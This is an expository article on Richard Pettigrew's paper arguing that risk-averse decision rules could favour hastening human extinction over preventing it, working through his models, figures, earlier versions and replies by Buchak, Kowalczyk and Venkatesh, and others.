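# Pettigrew's "Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction" and the case for risk-averse longtermism

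## The expected-value case for preventing extinction, and a rule that weighs risk

*Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (2022) is a working paper by Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher at the University of Bristol, about whether people who want to do good should work to prevent human extinction or to bring it about. Pettigrew starts from the most common argument for longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are securing a long future and making the lives in it go well. He accepts the argument's assumptions about which futures are good and which are bad, and changes only the rule for choosing between uncertain options, so that bad outcomes get extra weight. On his figures, a moderately risk-averse person following this rule should give money to hasten extinction. A second argument extends that advice to everyone, whether or not they are risk-averse. Pettigrew does not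 recommend acting on any of this. He thinks the conclusion must be wrong, but says he cannot find where the argument fails.

The first draft is dated 26 January 2022. Pettigrew issued the paper as Working Paper No. 2-2022 of the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford. In August 2022 he revised it under the title it has kept since, *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, and adapted that version for the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. The final version appeared in 2024 in the philosophy journal *The Monist* (volume 107, issue 2), directly before *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, a reply by Kowalczyk and Venkatesh. Over these two years Pettigrew changed some of the figures and examples and narrowed his target. In August 2022 he called the argument from expected goodness the central argument for longtermism.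 In the 2024 article he describes it as the one "most commonly given" and "by no means the only one", so his criticism applies less to longtermists who rely on a different argument.

### Counting the lives that extinction would prevent

At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed most people would see the greatest difference between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater", because survivors of the first could rebuild, while the second would cut off nearly all of civilisation's possible history. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If that whole possible history were a day,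 everything so far would fill a fraction of a second.

Parfit expected two groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would regret the lost happiness. Others, who see little value in a mere sum of happiness, would regret losing the science, art and moral progress that later centuries might have produced.

Pettigrew quantifies the comparison with a future of ten billion people at a time for a billion years, or 10^19 years of human life. Suppose the war that kills 99% cuts the population from 8 billion to 80 million, and recovery takes at most a thousand years. The loss is then less than 8 × 10^12 life-years. Extinction would mean losing more than 9 × 10^18 additional life-years, over a million times as many.

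Pettigrew uses expected value to choose between two charitable donations. In his simplified case, a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes insecticidal bed nets, has a 90% chance of saving ten young children, who each live another 70 years, and a 10% chance of achieving nothing. Its expected value is 0.9 × 700 = 630 life-years. The same money, given to an imaginary Longtermism Fund, lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million billion, or 10^-15. Since 9 × 10^18 life-years are at stake, this donation has an expected value of about 9,000 life-years, some fourteen times that of the nets, although it will almost certainly make no difference. Pettigrew stipulates the 10^-15, but the fund would have the higher expected value for any reduction greater than 7 × 10^-17.

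*The case for strong longtermism* (2021), by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, is the fullest statement of the case that Pettigrew has in view. According to Thornley's *Summary*, they put the expected number of future lives at 10^24 or more, because humanity might spread into space or create digital minds. They cite an estimate that spending $1.2 billion on finding the remaining large asteroids would lower the risk of extinction this century by one in 300 billion. With their population figure, that is around 300,000 extra lives in expectation for every $100. The corresponding figure for strengthening healthcare systems against pandemics is about 200 million, while the best charities that help people now save about 0.025 lives per $100.

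Nearly all of that gap comes from the estimate of 10^24 lives. Greaves and MacAskill also give a much lower estimate of 10^14, which assumes only a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts a billion years on Earth with ten billion lives per century. With that estimate, pandemic spending saves about 0.02 lives per $100, roughly the same as the best present-day charities, and asteroid detection saves far fewer. The argument therefore depends on multiplying very large numbers by very small ones, so the rule for combining them matters a great deal.

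### What is good, and how to choose

The life-years calculation has two separable parts. The first is an axiology, an account of how good or bad each possible outcome is, which here is a crude count of years lived. The second is a rule for choosing when nobody knows which outcome will follow. Here the rule is to maximise expected utility, which means multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, adding up the results for each option, and choosing the option with the highest total.

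Pettigrew refines the axiology before changing the decision rule. Because some lives are full of pleasure and others full of pain, he measures an outcome by total human pleasure minus total human pain, adjusted for intensity. His unit is the utile, equal to one human life-year of extraordinary pleasure, and a year of misery can have negative value. He uses this hedonist measure because it gives definite numbers, but he doesn't claim that it is correct, and he tries alternatives later.

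This first change complicates the simple sum, since a longer future is no longer always better. It could contain a billion years of happiness or a billion years of suffering, and making a long future more likely normally makes both of these more likely. Preventing extinction can still have the higher expected utility, as long as the happy future gains enough more probability than the miserable one. That is why, of the two imaginary charities in Pettigrew's model, the one that works to prevent extinction still ranks above the one that works to end humanity painlessly.

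The second change is to the rule. The longtermists Pettigrew has in mind are consequentialists, who judge acts by the goodness of their results. According to Pettigrew, consequentialism supplies the ends of moral action but leaves open how to choose the means when results are uncertain. Consequentialists usually fill this gap with the theory of rational choice, in which a person combines the probabilities of various outcomes with how much she values them. To make moral choices, she uses the same probabilities but replaces her own values with a measure of the impersonal good. Disputes about the rule within rational choice theory therefore also apply to its moral use.

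Those disputes are old. The philosopher Lara Buchak's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), describes expected utility as still the prevailing theory. It lists aversion to risk as one of four major challenges to that theory, along with infinite value, goods that can't readily be compared, and imprecise probabilities. Pettigrew goes further and says that expected utility theory is not the correct theory of rational choice. However, the first of his two arguments needs only the weaker claim that some people may rationally give bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would justify, and that they may carry this attitude over into moral choices.

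### Risk-weighted expected utility

Buchak is also the source of the rule that Pettigrew uses in place of expected utility. She set out risk-weighted expected utility, or REU, in her book *Risk and Rationality* (2013), as a generalisation of a theory that John Quiggin had proposed in 1982. Take an option with three possible outcomes. Their utilities, from worst to best, are u₁, u₂ and u₃, and their probabilities are p₁, p₂ and p₃. The expected utility of the option is

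EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + p₃u₃.

The probability of getting exactly a certain outcome equals the probability of getting at least that much, minus the probability of getting more. So the same sum has a longer form:

EU = [(p₁ + p₂ + p₃) − (p₂ + p₃)]u₁ + [(p₂ + p₃) − p₃]u₂ + p₃u₃.

Buchak applies a risk function, R, to each of these "at least" and "more than" probabilities:

REU = [R(p₁ + p₂ + p₃) − R(p₂ + p₃)]u₁ + [R(p₂ + p₃) − R(p₃)]u₂ + R(p₃)u₃.

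The function R maps each number between 0 and 1 to a number between 0 and 1, with R(0) = 0 and R(1) = 1. It must be continuous and strictly increasing, so a higher probability always gives a higher value. Pettigrew works with functions of the form R(x) = x^k. When k = 1, R(x) = x and REU is the same as expected utility. When k is above 1, R is convex and the person is risk-averse, giving worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities and better outcomes less. When k is below 1, the person is risk-seeking.

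Suppose the three outcomes are worth 0, 60 and 90 utiles, and each has a probability of one third. The expected utility is 50. With k = 2, the worst outcome gets a weight of 1 − 4/9 = 5/9, the middle one 4/9 − 1/9 = 3/9, and the best one 1/9, so the REU is 30.

An equivalent way of writing the formula is perhaps easier to grasp:

REU = u₁ + R(p₂ + p₃)(u₂ − u₁) + R(p₃)(u₃ − u₂).

The calculation starts with the utility of the worst outcome, since the option guarantees at least that much. It then adds each possible improvement in utility, multiplied by R of the probability of doing at least that well. A risk-averse person discounts unlikely improvements, and discounts them more steeply the less likely they are. As with expected utility, multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change the ranking of options.

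If extinction is the worst thing that can happen, giving extra weight to the worst outcome is a reason to prevent it. By Pettigrew's account, Buchak used her theory in her 2019 Parfit Memorial Lecture to argue that preventing extinction takes priority over improving the health of people alive now, which in turn takes priority over improving the chances of a wonderful far future. Pettigrew reaches a different conclusion because his model includes an outcome much worse than extinction, the long miserable future.

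### Forty-nine lives for certain, or perhaps a hundred

To make the case for weighing risk at all, Pettigrew uses a much smaller choice. Sheila is a utilitarian with money to donate. With one donation she can be certain that 49 extra people will live happy lives after her death. With the other there is a 50% chance of 100 extra happy people and a 50% chance of none. Count one utile for each happy life, and let N stand for whatever good the world will contain regardless. The expected utility of the gamble is N + 50 and that of the safe option is N + 49, so Sheila must gamble if she maximises expected utility. Pettigrew finds it quite rational for her to take the 49. (In the 2022 versions Sheila is a birdwatcher who is choosing between two nature reserves, and the numbers are new species seen.)

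REU allows her to prefer the safe option. That option has the same result in every case, so its REU is N + 49. The gamble gives her at least N, and a probability of one half of getting 100 more, so its REU is N + 100 × R(1/2). The safe option therefore has the higher REU whenever R(1/2) is below 0.49. If R(x) = x^k, any k above about 1.03 is enough.

Such slight risk aversion is enough because the two options are almost equally good to begin with. The example makes it plausible that a person may be somewhat cautious with other people's good, but it doesn't indicate how cautious she may be, and the argument about extinction needs a k well above 1.03.

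Sheila's caution is easy to confuse with the effect of money's diminishing value. Most people would rather have a million dollars than a coin toss for two million, and economists' standard explanation is that the second million adds less to a person's life than the first. On expected utility theory, risk aversion can be nothing more than this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows what this explanation leaves out by describing two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for certain to a coin toss between two cups and none. One loves coffee but cannot tolerate more than a single cup, so she gets less from the second. The other enjoys several cups equally, but would need a very valuable prospect before giving up a guaranteed minimum.

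Sheila resembles the second drinker. Utiles measure goodness itself, and on a total utilitarian axiology the hundredth happy life adds as much as the first. If she prefers the 49, it must be because of how she combines the possible results, and R represents that part of the calculation.

There is also a technical reason to doubt that diminishing returns explain ordinary caution. The economist Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that an expected-utility maximiser who is slightly cautious about small sums must be absurdly cautious about large ones. For example, a maximiser who would refuse a coin toss between losing $100 and winning $110 at every level of wealth must also refuse one between losing $1,000 and winning any amount, however large.

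The standard evidence against expected utility, though, is a set of choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. It involves four lotteries:

| Lottery | Chance of $0 | Chance of $1 million | Chance of $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 90% | none | 10% |
| L2 | 89% | 11% | none |
| L3 | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| L4 | none | 100% | none |

Most people prefer L1 to L2, since the chances of winning are nearly the same and the prize is five times as large. Most also prefer L4 to L3, since L4 makes them rich for certain. No assignment of utilities to the three prizes fits both preferences. With the utility of $0 set at zero, preferring L1 to L2 requires that 0.10 × u($5 million) be greater than 0.11 × u($1 million). Preferring L4 to L3 requires that u($1 million) be greater than 0.89 × u($1 million) + 0.10 × u($5 million). Subtracting 0.89 × u($1 million) from both sides leaves 0.11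 × u($1 million) greater than 0.10 × u($5 million), which contradicts the first requirement.

REU can accommodate both preferences, even for someone who values every dollar equally. If utility is the prize in millions and k = 3, L1 scores 0.005 against about 0.001 for L2, and L4 scores 1 against about 0.974 for L3. L3 scores lower than L4 because REU starts from a lottery's worst outcome and adds weighted gains, and L3 has a one-in-a-hundred chance of paying nothing.

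A preference can be common without being rational, and defenders of expected utility can explain the Allais choices without giving up the rule. They point out that someone who won nothing in L3 would regret having turned down a certain million, which makes that outcome worse than winning nothing in L1. Once the description of the prizes includes this regret, the choices no longer contradict expected utility. The same explanation is harder to give for Sheila, because Pettigrew put the happy lives after her death, when she can no longer regret anything.

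## How moderate risk aversion reverses the ranking

Pettigrew's model gives a donor with a large sum of money three choices. She can keep the money and leave the world as it is. She can give it to the Happy Future Fund, which works to prevent extinction and to improve the lives that follow. Or she can give it to the Quiet End Foundation, which works towards a painless end to humanity within the coming century. Pettigrew sorts everything that might happen into four futures. If she keeps the money, their values and probabilities are:

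| Future | What happens | Value in utiles | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long happy | Ten billion people at a time for a billion years, nearly all living with extraordinary pleasure | 10^19 | 10^-5 |
| Middling | A long future of mostly mediocre lives, or a shorter and happier one | 10^11 | The remainder, about 99% |
| Extinction | Humanity dies out within a century, after mediocre lives | 10^4 | 10^-2 |
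| Long miserable | As many people for as long, nearly all in unremitting pain | −10^19 | 10^-7 |

In Pettigrew's example, the long miserable future results from a small oligarchy enslaving almost everyone. Its value is equal and opposite to that of the long happy future, because he assumes that pain can be as bad as the greatest pleasure is good. He makes the happy future a hundred times more likely than the miserable one, following longtermists who expect the rise in average well-being over the past thousand years to continue. The middling future is a catch-all whose 10^11 utiles could come from ten years of ten billion extremely happy people, or from a billion years of lives that are, on average, barely worth living.

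A donation to either charity changes the chance of extinction by 10^-5, or one in a hundred thousand. (Pettigrew's text has "one in ten thousand", but this is a slip, since his formulas use 10^-5.) The Happy Future Fund lowers the chance from 1% to 0.999%, and the Quiet End Foundation raises it to 1.001%. The other three futures keep the same proportions to one another, so a donation to the Happy Future Fund raises the probability of each by about a thousandth of a percent of its original value, and a donation to the Quiet End Foundation lowers it by the same fraction.

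Someone who maximises expected utility would choose the Happy Future Fund. A donation to it adds about 10^-10 to the chance of the long happy future, which raises expected utility by a billion utiles. It also adds about 10^-12 to the chance of the long miserable future, which lowers expected utility by ten million. The net gain is about a billion utiles, and donating to the Quiet End Foundation instead would lower expected utility by about the same amount. By comparison, saving a hundred young children for certain would add about 7,000 years of ordinary life.

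### The point at which the order flips

Pettigrew then replaces expected utility with REU. When k is above 1.5, the ranking reverses, with the Quiet End Foundation first, doing nothing second and the Happy Future Fund last. He considers this degree of risk aversion moderate. A person with k = 1.5 would be roughly indifferent between 35 happy lives for certain and a coin toss between 100 and none.

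His figures also determine what happens at other values of k:

| k | Certain lives worth as much as a coin toss for 100 | Weight of long happy future | Weight of long miserable future | Effect of Happy Future Fund on REU, in utiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 10^-5 | 10^-7 | +1 billion |
| 1.2 | 44 | 10^-6 | 1.2 × 10^-7 | +110 million |
| 1.4 | 38 | 10^-7 | 1.4 × 10^-7 | +1.4 million |
| 1.5 | 35 | 3.2 × 10^-8 | 1.5 × 10^-7 | −9 million |
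| 2 | 25 | 10^-10 | 2 × 10^-7 | −18 million |

The Quiet End Foundation's effect is the same size as the Happy Future Fund's, but in the opposite direction. Risk aversion doesn't favor donating to medical charities either. At k = 1.5, saving the hundred children is worth at most 7,000 utiles, which is better than the Happy Future Fund but far less than the nine million from the Quiet End Foundation.

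The ranking reverses mostly because the best outcome loses weight. At k = 1.5, the long happy future has about a three-hundredth of the weight that its probability alone would give it, while the weight of the long miserable future grows by only half. The donor almost ignores a very good outcome because it is so unlikely, but she is not especially fixated on the worst case.

Let p be the probability of the long happy future and s that of the long miserable one. Their weights are p^k and 1 − (1 − s)^k, and the second is very close to ks when s is small. Suppose that a donation to the Happy Future Fund increases p and s by the same small fraction, d. The weight of the happy future then rises by about kd × p^k, and that of the miserable future by about kd × s. The middling future gains weight too, by about kd × 0.99^k. Multiplying these changes by the values of the three futures, and dividing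 by everything they have in common, gives the condition for the Happy Future Fund to have the higher REU:

p^k + 0.99^k × 10^-8 > s.

The 10^-8 is the value of the middling future divided by the value of the long happy one. Extinction is worth so little either way that it makes no visible difference. With Pettigrew's probabilities, the two sides are equal at k ≈ 1.41. Without the middling future, they would be equal at k = 1.4, where p^k falls to s.

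Under this condition, the result depends on how likely the happy future is, as well as on how much likelier it is than the miserable one. Suppose the happy future is still a hundred times likelier, but its probability is one in ten and that of the miserable future is one in a thousand. The ranking then reverses only when k reaches about 3. Someone with that k would rather save 13 lives for certain than take a 50% chance of saving 100, which makes them far more cautious than the person Pettigrew describes. An optimist about humanity's prospects can therefore be quite risk-averse and still want to prevent extinction.

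The second term matters when the miserable future is very unlikely. If s is one in a billion instead of one in ten million, the middling future alone satisfies the condition unless k is above roughly 200. Extinction is then the worse option for anyone with a remotely plausible attitude to risk. Nobody has good evidence about whether the chance of a billion years of near-universal misery is one in ten million or one in a billion, so the model's ranking depends on a guess.

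### The earlier versions

*Choosing a future for humanity* (2021), a Cardiff University blog post, contains Pettigrew's first sketch of the argument. It considers only three futures: painless extinction, a trillion happy lives and a trillion miserable ones. The Quiet End Foundation lowers the chances of the last two by equal amounts, while the Happy Future Fund raises the chance of the happy lives by twice as much as that of the miserable ones. Pettigrew concludes that even slight risk aversion favours extinction. This follows from REU if the happy future is initially very unlikely, but he gives no starting probabilities. If its chance were one half, his conclusion would require a k of nearly 1.6.

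In January 2022 Pettigrew kept the fixed shifts and added the middling future. The probabilities were 10^-6 for the long happy future, 10^-3 for extinction and 10^-9 for the long miserable future. The Quiet End Foundation again reduced the probabilities of both extreme futures by the same amount, although the happy one was a thousand times more likely. Those two changes cancel out in expected utility, so almost any risk aversion makes the foundation better than doing nothing. It overtakes the Happy Future Fund when k is about 1.04, although Pettigrew calculated the figures for k = 1.5.

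He also argued that trying to secure a happy future might make a miserable one more likely. Some virologists engineer more dangerous viruses to prepare treatments and vaccines, and those viruses could escape or fall into the wrong hands. He thought that research into AI safety and nuclear safety carries a similar risk, because imagining the worst uses of a technology may produce blueprints for them. The later model doesn't depend on this claim, since it assumes only that when extinction becomes less likely, every other future becomes proportionally more likely.

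The proportional model is more favourable to the Happy Future Fund, and its result depends much more on the value of the middling future. In January, Pettigrew set that value at 10^13 utiles, equivalent to ten billion very happy people living for a thousand years. In the later model it is a hundred times lower. If he had kept the January value with the later probabilities, the Happy Future Fund would have won at any plausible k.

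### Changing the probabilities

Pettigrew tests his result by changing the inputs one at a time. He first varies the chance of extinction, since his 1% is well below the one in six that the philosopher Toby Ord estimated in *The Precipice* (2020). For k of 1.5 or more, the Quiet End Foundation ranks first whatever that chance is. This follows from the condition above, because the chance of extinction affects only the small term for the middling future, as long as p and s stay much the same. The size of the donation's effect also matters little, because a larger effect increases the gains and losses together. Pettigrew tries effects from one in ten million to one in a hundred, and the ranking doesn't change.

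The result is less secure when the charities also improve the future if humanity survives. Pettigrew lets both do this, reasoning that the Quiet End Foundation could spend part of its money in the same way. He multiplies the chance of the long happy future by 2n, that of the middling future by n and that of the long miserable future by 1, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. In effect, the happy future becomes about twice as likely and the miserable one n times less likely.

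At k = 1.5, the Happy Future Fund ranks first almost as soon as n rises above 1. At k = 1.7, the Quiet End Foundation ranks first until n is nearly 5, and at k = 2 it still ranks first at n = 9. Pettigrew infers that for a person with k = 2, longtermists would have to shift their efforts very dramatically towards improving the future. But at n = 20, the chance of the miserable future is only 5 × 10^-9, and the middling future then determines the ranking for any k below about 70.

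The test is also strange because the improvements are worth far more than the effect on extinction that separates the two charities. At k = 1.5, halving the chance of the long miserable future is worth about 750 billion utiles, while the Quiet End Foundation's effect on extinction is worth nine million. A donor who could choose how to spend the money would put nearly all of it into improving the future and would have little reason to care which charity did the work.

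### Changing what counts as good

Pettigrew's axiology might also be mistaken, since it has so far counted only human pleasure and pain. But including animals and possible digital minds scales up both the happiness of the best future and the suffering of the worst, so the Happy Future Fund's ranking stays the same. Pettigrew adds that animals might not share in human progress. Average human well-being has risen over the past few centuries, but the well-being of livestock has fallen sharply while their numbers have grown.

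A more promising change is to count art, science and other achievements as good in themselves, beyond the pleasure they give. They would make the long happy future better, and their absence would not make the long miserable future any worse. In the 2024 article Pettigrew reports that the Quiet End Foundation stays ahead at k = 1.5 unless these goods multiply the value of the happy future by more than about 2.5, and at k = 1.6 unless they multiply it by more than about 8.5. (The condition above gives slightly higher factors, 2.9 and 9.)

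Those factors are large because Pettigrew adds the achievements only to a future with a probability of 10^-5. People in the middling future, which has a probability of about 99%, would presumably also write music and do science. At k = 1.5, raising that future's value from 10^11 to 7 × 10^11 utiles is enough to put the Happy Future Fund ahead. The increase equals sixty years of happiness for ten billion people, which is tiny compared with the billion years of the long happy future. Pettigrew never tests a change in the middling future's value alone, although the result is very sensitive to it.

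Pettigrew considers two further changes and thinks that neither helps. One is to count the existence of intelligent beings as good in itself, however they live, which would make even the long miserable future less bad. He replies that people value humanity for what it might do, such as making art or caring for one another, which it never does in the long miserable future. The other is to count the satisfaction of preferences, because most people want humanity to continue. He argues that they want it to continue in a good way, so a miserable future would frustrate their preferences as well as cause pain. He gives the same answer to an appeal to past generations, who made sacrifices on the understanding that humanity would go on.

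### Extinction as the worst case or the second worst

In her Parfit Memorial Lecture (transcript, Global Priorities Institute 2019), Buchak used the same rule to argue for preventing extinction. She compared three kinds of programme with equal expected utility. A health programme makes things slightly better whatever happens. "Existential insurance" lowers the small chance of a terrible event, such as nuclear war or extinction. An "existential lottery ticket" raises the small chance of something wonderful, such as settling other galaxies.

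A risk-neutral donor is indifferent between the three. A risk-averse donor prefers the insurance to the health programme, and the health programme to the lottery ticket, because the insurance helps only in the worst case and the lottery ticket only in the best. Buchak argues that risk aversion counts in favour of the insurance, not that donors should always buy it, since real programmes seldom have equal expected utility. She also notes that the chances are hard to estimate, and that a donor who dislikes this kind of uncertainty may still prefer the health programme.

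Preventing extinction counts as insurance only if nothing much worse can happen. When the model includes the long miserable future, the Quiet End Foundation provides the insurance, by Buchak's definition. Without that outcome, s is zero, the condition above holds for every k, and the Happy Future Fund always ranks higher. The same is true in practice if s is well below 10^-8. The choice between Buchak and Pettigrew therefore depends on how likely and how bad a future worse than extinction is, not only on whether one accepts risk aversion.

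### Other ways to avoid a miserable future

Even if avoiding a long miserable future is the priority, ending humanity may be a poor way to do it. In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh suggest working directly against the things that could make the future miserable, such as permanent totalitarianism, war and factory farming. They point out that, for the same reduction in the chance of misery, making a middling or happy future more likely is better than making extinction more likely, whatever one's attitude to risk. This is because, with any risk function, REU rises whenever probability moves from a worse outcome to a better one.

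On Pettigrew's figures, the Quiet End Foundation lowers the chance of the long miserable future by about one in a trillion. At k = 1.5 that reduction is worth 15 million utiles, but the foundation also makes the happy and middling futures less likely, which reduces its net benefit to nine million. A charity that moved the same probability from the miserable future to the middling one would keep the whole 15 million. It could match the foundation with only about 60% of that reduction. At k = 2 it would need about 90%, because a more cautious donor gives very little weight to the happy future, so making it less likely takes less away from the foundation's benefit.

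This doesn't establish that direct work is the better use of money, because the same sum might not buy the same reduction. Tyranny could return centuries after a successful campaign against it, while extinction would rule it out for good. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh anticipate this reply and answer that no real charity could do what the Quiet End Foundation does. Humanity could end voluntarily only if everyone stopped having children, which even Les Knight, who founded the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, doesn't expect. The remaining routes are violent or reckless, such as burning fossil fuels to trigger catastrophic warming, building weapons for a future great-power war, or rushing to build AI that might kill everyone. Each could fail to end humanity and leave the survivors much worse off.

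At k = 1.5, this side effect cancels the foundation's net gain if its work adds just six in ten trillion to the chance of a long miserable future, which is about one 17-millionth of the probability it adds to extinction. A plan that relied on war or climate collapse would almost certainly exceed this limit. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh accept that extinction sooner might still be better than extinction later if those were the only options, but they deny that people have only those options.

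## Whose attitude to risk should count

The calculation so far applies only to donors who are risk-averse themselves. A risk-neutral donor with the same axiology can still support the Happy Future Fund. Pettigrew's second argument removes this exception. It keeps the axiology and the REU formula but requires the donor to use a risk function that combines the attitudes of everyone her choice might affect, with extra weight for the more risk-averse. Experiments suggest that most people are fairly risk-averse, and Pettigrew expects that to continue. The combined function may therefore be risk-averse enough to favour the Quiet End Foundation, whatever the donor's own attitude.

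In the 2022 versions, Pettigrew supports this with a mountaineering case. Eight climbers have roped themselves together, and their leader reaches a section where a fall would drag all of them down and badly injure them. She can hardly turn back once she starts climbing it, and the weather gives her no time to consult anyone. She knows that all eight agree about the chances, want the summit equally and fear injury equally. They differ only in their attitudes to risk, so five would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back.

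In the 2024 article, Pettigrew replaces the climbers with the organiser of an indoor event during the COVID-19 pandemic, who can spend her budget on better air filters or better food. She is risk-neutral, and the food has the higher expected utility. Her guests agree with her about the probabilities and the values, but most are risk-averse enough to prefer the filters. Pettigrew thinks she should buy the filters.

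This case is more familiar than the climbers, but it supports a weaker conclusion. Most of the guests want the filters, so a simple vote would give the same answer. Among the climbers, the cautious are outnumbered, so that example provides a reason to give cautious people more than an equal say.

### From Buchak's principle to Pettigrew's

Buchak had already proposed a rule, the Risk Principle, for choosing on behalf of one other person. Under this rule, you should use the person's own attitude to risk if you know it, and otherwise assume "the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason". A person could care about almost nothing except the worst case without being irrational, but Buchak would not count that attitude as reasonable. According to Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, she puts the limit close to the point where the worse half of the possible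 results matters five times as much as the better half. That makes R(1/2) equal to 1/6, or k about 2.6. This is well above 1.41, where the ranking reverses in Pettigrew's model, so Buchak's default would favour the Quiet End Foundation.

Pettigrew considers the default too strict, because it ignores any evidence that falls short of knowledge. The Risk Principle forbids you to take a risk for an acquaintance even if there is only a one-in-a-million chance that he would refuse it. Buchak defends the default by comparing risk with ice cream. The fact that most people like chocolate is a reason to buy it for an acquaintance, even though a sizeable minority would rather have vanilla, but she thinks most people's willingness to accept a risk is not enough reason to impose it on him when a sizeable minority would refuse. Pettigrew agrees about sizeable minorities, but he doubts that even the one-in-a-million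 person who would refuse could find fault with someone who had relied on such strong evidence.

Under his revised principle, the chooser therefore weights each attitude the person might have by its likelihood, then shifts some weight towards the more cautious ones. The same applies to groups. A government may build nuclear power stations even though some reasonable people think them too dangerous, as long as it has given those people's caution extra weight. When it is unclear which population the choice will affect, the chooser first combines the attitudes within each possible population, then combines the results, again giving extra weight to the more cautious ones.

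Pettigrew also limits the principle to choices that could harm someone. If a holiday in Budapest would be very good, and one in Bucharest would be either good or wonderful, he may book Bucharest without deferring to a risk-averse companion. The principle still applies to the choice between the two charities, since the long miserable future is about as harmful as any outcome could be.

How to combine the attitudes remains open. As an illustration, Pettigrew suggests a weighted average of the individual risk functions,

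R_G = λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂ + … + λₙRₙ,

where the weights λ add up to 1 and are larger for more risk-averse people. On his own figures for the four futures, they would have to be very much larger. Suppose some people are risk-neutral and all the others have k = 2. The Happy Future Fund then ranks first as soon as the risk-neutral people hold 2% of the total weight. If they made up a tenth of the population, the Quiet End Foundation could win only if each of them counted for less than about a sixth as much as anyone else.

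This happens because the long happy future, which has almost no weight at k = 2, keeps its full 10^-5 for risk-neutral people. Two per cent of that is 2 × 10^-7, which matches the weight of the long miserable future. People who enjoy risk would have even more influence. At k = 0.5, they would need only slightly more than 0.01 per cent of the total weight. Averaging the exponents gives a different result. If half the weight goes to people with k = 1 and half to people with k = 2, the average is 1.5, and the Quiet End Foundation wins. The claim that everyone should favour extinction therefore depends on how many people are risk-averse and on which method is used to combine their attitudes, which Pettigrew doesn't specify.

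In the January 2022 version, Pettigrew also considers whether people in a happy future might be less cautious than people now. Risk aversion may have evolved because resources were scarce, a few decisions had very high stakes, or people lived in small groups. A billion good years could remove those pressures. Pettigrew replies that the change would take a long time and that it isn't clear what would drive it. The cautious populations of the other futures would still get extra weight, though with a weighted average it would have to be enormous.

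Pettigrew has a further reply if the happy future's risk-takers do prove decisive. They would be lucky to live in the good outcome, whereas the people suffering in the miserable future would have wanted to avoid the gamble, so he suggests giving those unlucky people still more weight. But the model already includes their suffering, and he does not explain why it should also increase their influence over the risk function.

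### Harm without consent

The intuition about the climbers may have a simpler source. In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh suggest that the leader should turn back because she has a duty not to expose others to a serious risk of harm without their consent. They claim that such a duty explains the common reaction better than Pettigrew's principle does, though they don't insist that there is one.

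They support this with two further cases. It seems fine to give someone a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash, even if she might be risk-averse. A duty about harm allows this directly, whereas Pettigrew needs his restriction to harmful choices to allow it. It also seems fine to perform a risky but promising operation on a patient who has agreed to it, although the surgeon doesn't know the patient's attitude to risk. Pettigrew can answer that the patient's agreement is good evidence that he finds the risk acceptable, and the revised principle takes evidence into account. The raffle is harder for Pettigrew to explain, because there is no evident reason for his restriction except to get such cases right.

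Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also object to giving caution extra weight. People can complain that a choice made for them was too cautious or that it was too risky, and Kowalczyk and Venkatesh see no principled reason to take complaints about risk more seriously. One even-handed alternative would rank one option above another only if every reasonable attitude to risk agrees. If both risk neutrality and k = 2 are reasonable, this rule would rank neither of Pettigrew's charities above the other.

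A more basic objection, raised by a commenter named Alejandro on the forum version of Pettigrew's paper, is that a total utilitarian has no intrinsic reason to defer to other people's attitudes to risk. On this view, a risk-neutral utilitarian leading the climb should carry on unless the others' annoyance would outweigh the benefit. Alejandro compares this with Sheila diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. If a friend tells her that his moral values forbid it, she can listen and still act on her own values.

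Pettigrew replied that there may be a fact about which axiology is correct, so Sheila can think that her friend is wrong. Attitudes to risk, he said, are more like preferences, and nobody's is the correct one. But he granted that a total utilitarian could consistently ignore other people's attitudes, and said he wasn't clear how to settle the matter. His reply explains why the donor can't claim that her own attitude is the correct one, but not why she should replace it with anyone else's.

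### Options that everyone would reject

If the purpose of combining attitudes is to respect the people affected, the rule should not impose an option that all of them would reject. The principle that rules this out is ex ante Pareto: it is wrong to choose an option when everyone affected prefers another one beforehand. Pettigrew admits that his rule can violate it, and gives an example. Ann is risk-neutral and Bob is slightly risk-averse, with k = 1.4. A fair coin decides their utilities under two options:

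| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | Ann 12, Bob 0 (total 12) | Ann −8, Bob 0 (total −8) |
| B | Ann 1, Bob 12 (total 13) | Ann 1, Bob −8 (total −7) |

Ann prefers A because it gives her the gamble, which is worth 2 to her in expectation, while B gives her 1. Bob also prefers A because it gives him 0, while the gamble he would face under B has an REU for him of −8 + 20 × (1/2)^1.4, or about −0.42. Yet the total is higher under B whichever way the coin lands, so anyone who applies REU to the total must choose B.

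Pettigrew responds that the longtermist's own rule does the same. The expected total is 3 for B and 2 for A, and any plausible rule will pick B because its total is certain to be higher. He attributes the conflict to the difference between Ann's and Bob's attitudes to risk.

Total utilitarianism can override people's preferences even when they share the same attitude to risk. Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, compares a guaranteed 3 units of welfare for each of two people with a coin toss that gives 8 to one of them and nothing to the other. If both have k = 2, the toss is worth 2 to each, so both prefer the guaranteed 3. But total welfare is 8 with the toss and 6 without it, so a total utilitarian must choose the toss.

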